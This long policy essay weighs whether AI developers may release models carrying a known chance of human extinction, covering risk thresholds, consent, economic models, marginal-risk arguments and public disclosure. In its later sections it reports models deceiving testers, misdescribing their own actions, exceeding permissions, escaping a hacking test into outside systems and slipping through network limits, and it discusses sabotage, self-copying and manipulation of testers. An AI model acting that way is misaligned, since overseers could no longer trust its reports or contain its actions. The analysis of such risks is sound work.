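Suppose a developer calculates that its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and has already allowed for mistakes in the calculation. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 820,000 expected deaths. The argument against releasing the model is short:

1. The developer has good reason to believe that releasing the model carries a non-negligible chance of catastrophe.
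2. Nobody may impose such a chance on people who have not agreed to it without sufficient justification.
3. No sufficient justification exists.
4. So the developer should not release the model.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the question with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. He grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but argues that Altman was risking eight billion lives instead of four, without knowing the probability or asking the people at risk.

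The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to release the model has to reject one of them.

### How much risk is too much

Every model has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Häggström points out that even crossing the road does, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He would not object to a model with a 10^−30 chance of ending civilisation. A "known risk" therefore matters only above some threshold, and hardly anyone in AI has set one as a probability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the thresholds that companies and campaigners have proposed since the Seoul AI summit of 2024 are largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

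A few individuals have named a number.

| Who proposed it, and for what | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Expected deaths at that level |
|---|---|---|
| The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for continued AI development | 2% | 164 million |
| A contributor to an online forum, for each new GPT | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Another forum contributor, for each new AI system | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
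| The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for AI systems | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 82 to 8 |

The invented model from the last two sections, at 11.5 in a million, would meet the first two standards and fail the others.

Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because he thinks AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. A company cannot apply his figure to a single model, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

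In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be ten to a hundred times lower. Measured in expected deaths, this limit is more lenient than the nuclear one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, the nuclear limit would allow 0.001 expected deaths a year, while Russell's limit for extinction would allow at least 8. He also says that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies that he puts their risk at about 1 in 1,000.

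According to Ziosi and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The risk of dying in an extinction event is the same for everyone, so someone who cared only about their own safety could apply these figures to AI directly. But the industry did not choose them for events that would kill everyone at once.

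Safety engineers sometimes accept a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that this test is hard to apply to existential catastrophe because the harm appears to be infinite, even if its probability is negligible. No cost could be disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the test would forbid even everyday activities such as crossing the road.

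Häggström has a milder version of the same worry. He calculates that a 1 in a million extinction risk means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he hesitates to ban the product on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to strange conclusions. Counting future people makes this problem worse, since with a conservative estimate of 10^16 future lives, the same risk means 10 billion expected deaths.

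When the forum contributor proposed accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction per model, another reader thought it was wild to give up 800,000 lives in expectation for GPT-5. A third replied that any decision on this scale, including a decision not to release, affects a very large number of lives in expectation. That seems right, so deciding whether to release a model requires an estimate of how many deaths the release would prevent, as well as how many it would cause.

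#### Risks that add up

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for a threshold of zero. If people accept a risk of extinction whenever someone offers them a good enough reason, the risks accumulate until extinction is nearly certain, so they have to refuse now. (It makes exceptions for AI that reduces other extinction risks by more than it adds, and for avoiding a fate worse than extinction.)

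The arithmetic is less alarming for small risks. At 1 in a million per release, it would take about 693,000 releases to bring the chance of extinction to one half. If each release were half as risky as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first risk. A commenter also pointed out that successfully building very advanced AI might make the world safe enough to end the series of risks. But the way risks accumulate is a good reason to limit the total. If society would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over a decade in which companies release 40 frontier models, the limit for each model, split equally, would be 1 in 400,000.

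#### Who has to prove what

The first premise requires "good reason to believe" that the risk is above the threshold. Häggström would hold developers to a stricter standard, under which they must convincingly demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. No calculation available today can show that a frontier model's risk is below one in a million, so developers could release nothing if they had to prove this by calculation. They could release any model if critics instead had to prove that the risk was higher than that.

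For now, a developer can take a middle position by arguing that its model is too weak to kill everyone even if everything else goes wrong. Most people who fear AI accept this about present models. This is also why Axios' comparison with aviation doesn't quite work. In it, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger might reasonably stay on board and demand that Boeing stop work on the next generation. The 10% estimate is a reason to oppose the programme, but it is a reason to withhold a particular model only if that model might cause the catastrophe.

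### Consent, and the risks people already live with

*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's accusation that technology executives are playing Russian roulette. The executives decide whether to take the risk, but it falls on the world's population, which was never asked whether it wanted frontier AI.

Individual consent can't be the rule, though. In medicine a patient can refuse treatment, but Häggström explains that giving every person a veto over large engineering projects would prohibit nearly all of them. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so they haven't really given informed consent. He concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but no country has held such an election.

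Societies impose many risks without consent, such as the danger cars pose to pedestrians. But most pedestrians also benefit from road transport, a government they can vote out sets the speed limits, and a driver who injures someone has to pay. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or compensate, so the threat of damages cannot make a developer careful. The developer's own government also answers to only a small part of the population at risk. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would be closer to how societies handle reactors and roads.

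The second premise holds in this weaker form. A developer needs a justification it could defend to the people it endangers, including those who will never use its products, but it does not need everyone's permission.

### What the benefits could justify

Advanced AI might make people much richer and help them live longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much extinction risk this would be worth; a peer-reviewed version, Jones (2024), followed. Without AI, he assumes, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance that everyone dies at the start. Society should adopt AI if that chance is below

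δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

The result depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. Jones sets today's average American consumption at 1 and values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

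With γ = 2, a year of life at consumption c is then worth 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, so it isn't worth much risk of losing all one's remaining years. With γ = 1, a year is worth 6 + ln c, which has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in wealth can justify almost any such risk.

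| What AI brings if all goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, and the death rate halves | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2 or 3, those added years matter far more than any amount of money, because longer life and extinction risk are both measured in years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

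Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones gave later years more weight, the cutoff for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. But with the lower death rate, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

Jones does not claim to know the right answer. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and admits that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for a pause, and its results, which Houlden corrected in August 2025 after a coding error, include cases in which pausing is best.

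#### From a whole technology to one model

Jones's cutoffs are all more than a million times Russell's level, but they apply to adopting a technology that transforms the economy, and a single release brings a much smaller benefit. With γ = 2 and no AI, Jones's assumptions make the whole future worth 325 in units where a year of life today is worth 6. Suppose a new model would raise everyone's consumption by 1% for a year, until a better model replaced it. That would add about 0.01 in the same units, so the highest risk worth taking would be 0.01/325, or about 1 in 32,500.

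A gain of 1% would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is enormous for one product. If customers could get nine tenths of that gain from models already on sale, the cutoff would fall to about 1 in 325,000. The invented model, with a risk of about 1 in 87,000, would be worth releasing if it provided the whole gain, but not if it added only the remaining tenth. An economist can therefore reject Russell's level as far too strict and still conclude that most new models should carry almost no risk of extinction.

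#### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets much higher cutoffs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy as long as

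(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% would be worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

This argument compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for progress on safety, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. About 62 million people, or 0.76% of humanity, die each year at the present rate. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year of safety work is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than roughly three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who puts that risk at 10% could easily believe that a year of work would lower it by that much.

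In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the forum version, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he set aside an analysis that would include future generations. Critics in the discussion of the paper said this could not be a basis for society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about distant generations or foreigners. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

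Even a reader who agrees with Bostrom can't use his 97% figure to defend releasing a particular model. A model released next month will not extend anyone's life to 1,400 years. The only loss from withholding it would be any resulting delay to the superintelligence that might do so.

### If a rival will release an equal model anyway

A developer whose model fails all these tests may still argue that withholding it would not make anyone safer. If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, anyone who wants to misuse such a model will use the rival's, which is just as likely to escape control. The company that holds back also loses influence over other companies and governments, along with the revenue that pays for its safety research. If it is the more careful of the two, its customers will move to a more dangerous product. So even a developer who believes the worst fears about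 AI could conclude that the marginal risk of releasing the model could be close to zero, or negative.

#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic adopted a version of this argument on 24 February 2026. Its original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment also covered deployment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the unconditional pledge. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

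Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. No single company could provide some of the protections that the old policy might have demanded. The think tank RAND, for example, had described its highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible".

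Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If it relies on marginal-risk reasoning while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve any decision in which that reasoning plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to say when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small.

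These conditions make the argument harder to abuse. But Anthropic gave up a firm promise because of a prediction about its competitors, and it conceded that the situation it feared, in which a responsible company pauses and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders considered dropping the promise a broken commitment, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

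#### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 whether one of them releases its model or all four do. Each correctly predicts that the other three will release, so each calculates that its own release adds no risk. All four release their models, and none of their calculations includes the 8.2 million expected deaths that they would have avoided if all four had held back.

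None of the four has miscalculated. Marginal risk is the right measure for one company deciding what to do while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, but not for judging whether the industry's behaviour is acceptable or whether a government should intervene.

A model's marginal risk also depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use various baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matches a rival's can hardly do that. If companies take turns releasing models that are each 20% riskier than the most dangerous one on sale, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about six times as high.

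The argument also undermines its own case for release. If a rival offers an equally good model, that reduces both the marginal risk and the marginal benefit of release, and the public loses almost nothing if the company withholds its own. The remaining benefit is mostly the company's revenue and influence, so the case depends on whether the company would use them to make the world safer. Outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence of this, because every developer has an incentive to believe it about itself.

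AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, explains how ordinary people could release a model they know might cause human extinction, without wanting anyone to die. In one example, a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet sees a 1% chance that it threatens humanity. This person cares a lot about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their career. Cancelling the project would badly damage that career, while going ahead carries a 1% chance of losing something they value at less than ten careers. Nearly all of the harm would fall on other people, so someone who weighs the decision this way will take more risk than is good for society. If they also believe somebody else would deploy the model anyway, the personal downside of going ahead looks even smaller.

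*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. So a developer's willingness to risk its own employees' lives along with everyone else's doesn't show that the gamble is a good one.

Häggström accepts that the belief that "someone else will do it" helps explain the companies' behaviour, but he doesn't think it excuses them. In his view, a company that acts on this belief for commercial gain is like a player who always betrays the other in a prisoner's dilemma. The belief can also be wrong. No leading company has shut down and announced that its product might kill everyone, and people disagree about what would happen if one did. Some expect that governments and rivals would take notice, while others think the public would assume that the company had run out of money.

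If competition really forces companies to take these risks, they should welcome rules that bind all of them. By September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both called for slower development. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general then asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said.

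### Why withholding a model may not remove the risk

Anthropic's Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. It hasn't said that the model is too dangerous. But its staff use both models "heavily" for coding, generating data and tasks the models carry out on their own. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability.

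Withholding a model from release prevents the public from misusing it, but the model can still sabotage safety research, copy itself to outside computers or help build a more dangerous successor. The hypothetical researcher at the start of this report put the risk from her employer's new model at 1% once she included its help with research. Withholding that model would leave nearly all of that risk in place. Outsiders would also learn less about the model. METR's confidence in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came partly from weeks of public use, which a model kept in-house never gets.

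OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release for safety reasons after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond what it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product despite facing competition.

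But OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget reports that the company will investigate what went wrong, use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour. This might fix the problem or teach the model to hide its deception better, and OpenAI would have to use the same kind of tests to tell which had happened.

Some of the harm from OpenAI's agents occurred during development. The agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face after escaping a test of their hacking ability. In another case, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped the affected training run and temporarily halted similar work. A decision about release comes too late to prevent incidents like these. Even testing a model involves some internal deployment, and Häggström warns that a sufficiently persuasive model could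 manipulate the people testing it.

The argument's premises are not specific to release. If a developer may not impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction on the world by selling a model, it may not impose the same chance by running the model internally. The conclusion should therefore cover every use of the model and the decision to train it.

### A model that helps defenders, and one nobody can recall

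Withholding a dangerous model is sometimes riskier than releasing it. Suppose attackers with other tools have a 20 in a million chance of causing extinction. A new model would help defenders reduce this to 12 in a million, but would add 3 in a million of its own. Releasing it would lower the total from 20 to 15 in a million, which saves 41,000 lives in expectation. The developer should release the model even though it has a known risk that nobody has consented to, because the third premise is false in this case.

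Claude Mythos was a partial example. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system, and at first considered it too dangerous for the general public, so it gave access only to certain customers. In May 2026 the company announced that stronger safeguards would let it release models of similar ability to all customers within weeks (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026).

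Giving defenders access first provides much of the benefit while keeping the model away from most attackers. How well this works depends on how quickly the defenders can act. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a head start long enough for cybersecurity could be useless in biology. Because the developer profits from a wide release, somebody else should check its claim that the model mainly helps defenders.

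A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The invented model's risk of 11.5 in a million consisted of 1.5 from the developer's calculation and 10 from the possibility that the calculation was flawed. If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it might discover such a flaw and shut the model down in time in nine cases out of ten. That would reduce the 10 to 1 and the total to 2.5 in a million. If the developer published the weights, the total would remain at 11.5 or higher, because nobody could recall the copies or stop people from modifying them. Publishing the weights would therefore need greater benefits to justify it, perhaps that outside researchers could study the model or that users would no longer depend on one company.

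The competition argument is strongest when equally capable weights are already public. Nobody can withdraw those weights, and another model of the same ability adds little risk. Otherwise, a developer has to guess whether a rival will release an equal model, and its own decision may influence the rival's. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of ability cannot use this defence, and its release makes the defence available to every later developer.

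## Whether the estimate should be made public

Publishing an estimate of a model's extinction risk and releasing the model are separate decisions. A law could require a developer to publish an estimate for every model and still let it release them all. A regulator could also read the estimate in private and block the release without publishing it. Announcing a risk doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. If Häggström's taxi driver tells his passengers that the jump has a 1% chance of killing them, he has been honest, but they still have good reason to stop him. An estimate can also matter for a model that never goes on sale if the company's own staff use it heavily, as Anthropic's staff do with Model 2.

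### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta about the dangers of AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), their representatives testified under oath, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena from the city.

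KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She added that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called this answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

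Dwyer was partly right. If a 1% risk is already too high, a developer should not train a model, whether its risk is 10% or 20%. But she had just said that she didn't know the risk, so she couldn't say whether OpenAI's models were below 1% either. Anyone who would reject a model with a 1% risk needs some reason to think a model's risk is lower before accepting it. Her answer therefore requires an estimate, or at least an upper bound.

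Nobody can tell whether a case for human control is strong enough without at least a rough idea of how likely control is to fail and how likely a catastrophe would then be. OpenAI could reply that a strong case makes a number unnecessary, which might be true for a weak model. But if OpenAI is 95% sure it can control a new model, and thinks that a model out of control would have a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, a level Dwyer had called unacceptable. To get the risk down to one in a million, OpenAI would have to be 99.9995% sure it can control the model.

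Dwyer added that what mattered was the commitment to safety. But two developers can be equally committed and still run very different risks if one has a much more capable model.

Menin's question was also flawed. It covered AI in general, with no time period and no definition of the catastrophe, and a witness could even have taken it to be about how many people would die. "I don't know" is a fair answer to that question, but it would have been a much worse one if Menin had asked for the probability that OpenAI's most capable current model would contribute decisively to human extinction within ten years.

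The day before the hearing, Politico published a remark by Sam Altman that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Dugan reports in the *Wall Street Journal* that Menin asked the companies why the public should accept this trade-off. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that getting the technology to as many people as possible was important. This answer describes the benefit but not the size of the risk, and people need to know both to judge whether the trade-off is a good one.

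### What people at risk could do with a number

A developer that endangers people needs a justification it could defend to them, and they can't assess that justification without knowing how large the danger is. So they have a claim to be told, even if the developer would dislike their reaction. Although they can't opt out of the risk, they can vote, protest, or decline to work for the company or invest in it.

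The usual worry is that people would panic or misread the number. Experiments on how people judge other risks give this some support. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed studies in which members of the public overestimated how many deaths result from rare causes such as botulism and fireworks. When the researchers made an accident less likely but more destructive, keeping the expected loss the same, people responded more to the size of the loss than to the lower probability. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, cites consumers who would pay far more to cut a product risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than for a larger reduction that left some risk in place. Readers might therefore react to a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction much as they would to a 1 in 100 chance, because they notice that the outcome is extinction and that the risk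 is not zero.

A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82,000 expected deaths, so a person who is alarmed by such an estimate may have understood it correctly.

Withholding estimates doesn't keep the public calm either, because people hear numbers from other sources. At the hearing, Jacob Coxon testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. No company offered its own figure. As a result, nearly all the numbers that reach the public are p(doom) estimates from individuals who chose to speak. If a developer honestly put the extinction risk from its current model at 1 in 100,000, publishing that estimate would probably reassure more people than it frightened.

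#### Whether frightening numbers are advertising

Some people suspect the opposite motive, that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and The Indian Express reported that some investors thought Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion.

The suspicion that developers exaggerate risk for commercial gain is more plausible for p(doom) than for an estimate about one model. A company can say that future AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone without having to withdraw anything, but saying that the model it sells today has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so would invite customers, insurers and governments to act. A company that cared only about its share price would therefore give high figures for the technology and low ones for its own product. Public statements so far fit that pattern, but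 an honest researcher who thinks the danger lies in future systems would say the same things, so outsiders can't tell the motive from the statements alone. If developers published their reasoning along with the number, outsiders could at least judge whether the reasoning supported it.

### How people reacted to the September figures

Coxon's thread, and Evan Hubinger's reply putting the risk above 10%, are the closest thing so far to a test of disclosure. The figures drew attention within days. According to The Indian Express, the Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to "wake up", and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the government's in-house AI safety researchers, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a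 not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026)). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI soon agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

President Trump reacted differently. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He worried instead that the United States might lose its lead over China. *It's going to be fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We'll always have something to stop them." It also reports, citing an unnamed industry source, that the administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried, while most other officials wanted to go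 faster. A few days later Trump told a technology summit that the whole thing was "a hoax", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal his campaign against the warnings had become.

It is hard to say how much the September estimates affected policy. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had said in July that his AI bill would address catastrophic risks, and six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits the same month. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's thread, too soon for the thread to have prompted it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so lawmakers already had a reason to worry apart from any forecast. The estimates seem to have sped up work that was already under way, but they did not lead quickly to federal rules. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that in November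 the president's AI task force discussed how to encourage companies in critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, but the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

There is less evidence about the public, but none of it looks like panic. Many people saw the thread, and protesters against AI and data centres gathered near City Hall on the day of the New York hearing. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 23% of Americans said Trump had handled AI well and 57% said he had handled it poorly. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of what they thought of a 10% chance of extinction.

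The September figures were also a poor sample of what a developer might publish. They were personal forecasts about AI as a whole, with no calculation attached, so readers could hardly check them. A worked estimate for one model would give critics a calculation to dispute. It might still have made no difference to Trump, whose stated reason for pressing ahead was China.

### Numbers that other people can check

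If two developers both call their risk "low", nobody can tell whose is higher. With numbers, readers could compare them, provided the developers had estimated the same thing. Readers could also see whether the risk was rising from one model to the next, and a critic could say which figure was wrong and by how much.

Putting numbers on a risk also exposes weak assumptions, especially if outsiders can see the calculations. An internal memo at General Motors (GM) estimated the benefit of preventing fuel fires at $2.20 for each new vehicle. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59, so the change did not appear worthwhile. But Viscusi points out that GM valued a life at only about $200,000. By the time the case came to trial, economists supported a value of $7 million, which would have raised the benefit to $77 a vehicle, nine times the cost. An outside economist could have quickly spotted that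 GM's value was too low, but the memo became notorious only after people had been burned.

#### False precision

A published figure of 1.5 in a million looks like a measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that policymakers will mistake such estimates for measurements. A developer can reduce this danger by publishing a range, though journalists may still pick one number from it for the headline.

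Keeping the estimate private doesn't solve the problem, because a precise number can mislead managers too, and they want to release the product. Replacing the number with a verbal description doesn't solve it either, because that only hides the uncertainty.

#### Pressure to report low numbers

Once a published estimate affects sales, the developer has a strong incentive to make it small, and it can do this without lying. The hypothetical researcher's estimates for her employer's new model ranged from 1% down to 1 in 500,000, depending on what she counted, and her employer could honestly publish the lowest. It could also consult experts it already knows aren't very worried about AI.

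If customers compare published estimates, they could reward less careful developers. Suppose one developer searches thoroughly for ways its model could go wrong and reports an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, while another searches for an hour and reports 1 in a million. A customer who trusts these figures will buy from the second developer. After a few years of this, the first may search less thoroughly.

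Developers are under the same pressure when they choose between "low" and "very low", so this doesn't favor words over numbers, but it is a good reason not to let each developer decide what to count. Without a common definition or outside checks, published numbers could easily mislead people more than publishing nothing would.

#### Details that help attackers

An overall risk estimate, such as "one in 100,000", reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker, but the analysis behind it could. If a developer wrote that its biology filter missed a tenth of all requests phrased in a certain way, attackers would learn how to phrase theirs. Even without such details, thieves might infer which model was worth stealing from a sharp rise in the part of the estimate that covers biological misuse.

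The developer could publish the total and a rough breakdown, and show the rest to reviewers in confidence, much as Anthropic did with METR for its first sabotage report. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the reviewers about the unpublished parts.

Companies also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Dugan reports that OpenAI had dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. At the hearing, Dwyer said that she had played no part in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason for it. She also said that the company's policies protect employees who report safety concerns. Whatever happened in that case, a developer is badly placed to judge whether a secret is dangerous or merely embarrassing, so the reviewers should make that judgment.

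### Whether rivals would hold back

Developers that know one another's estimates may find it easier to stop together. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. In arbitrary units, each gains 10 if both pause, loses 5 if it pauses alone, and gets nothing if it carries on. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worthwhile when

10p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above one third. Now suppose both developers are privately frightened enough of their next models to pause, but each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other feels the same way. Pausing then has an expected value of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so both carry on, although both would rather have stopped. If they published their estimates and believed each other, they could pause and gain 10 each.

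The result in this example depends on the payoffs. If a developer could gain 15 by continuing while its rival paused, it would continue whatever the rival believed. It would also have a motive to publish an alarming estimate to get its rival to pause. Publishing estimates can therefore clear up a misunderstanding between developers that both want to pause, but it can't make a developer want to pause. Someone would also still have to verify that each side had stopped.

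Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic in September suggest that some of this misunderstanding exists. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the industry on the pace of new releases. Altman's remark was meant only for employees, and the press learned of it from people who asked not to be named. But a company risks very little by agreeing with a rival in public, and KSAT notes that a coordinated slowdown still faces several obstacles.

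Governments may be in a similar position. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, and Chinese officials presumably worry about falling behind the United States. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Council that misaligned AI was "everyone's adversary" and might one day be more powerful than China. A government that believed this would have a reason to restrain its own developers even if it did not trust the other government at all, because winning the race would not protect it from an AI that kills everyone.

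However, two governments could exchange estimates in private, and so could two companies if competition law allowed it. This argument therefore supports sharing the numbers more than publishing them. Publishing, though, makes it harder for a developer to give its rivals a frightening figure and its customers a comforting one.

### When a risk analysis becomes evidence

A company that writes down the chance that its product will kill people may later have to explain the document to a jury. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in one of its cars suffered severe burns. GM's fuel-tank memo was central to the case. One juror told reporters that people seemed to be "just like numbers" to the company.

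*Corporate risk analysis* (2000), by the legal scholar and economist W. Kip Viscusi, describes an experiment to find out whether juries were punishing companies for accepting a risk or for having analysed it. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had kept a faulty electrical design, after which people burned to death. A safer design would have cost $400 a vehicle, or $40 million in all, and would have prevented ten expected deaths. Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. Viscusi later ran a sequel with about 200 more people, in which the company either ignored its analysis or explained why such analyses were useful.

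| What the mock jurors read about the company | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| It did one and valued a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It did one and valued a life at $3 million, as the government did | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did one, and the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
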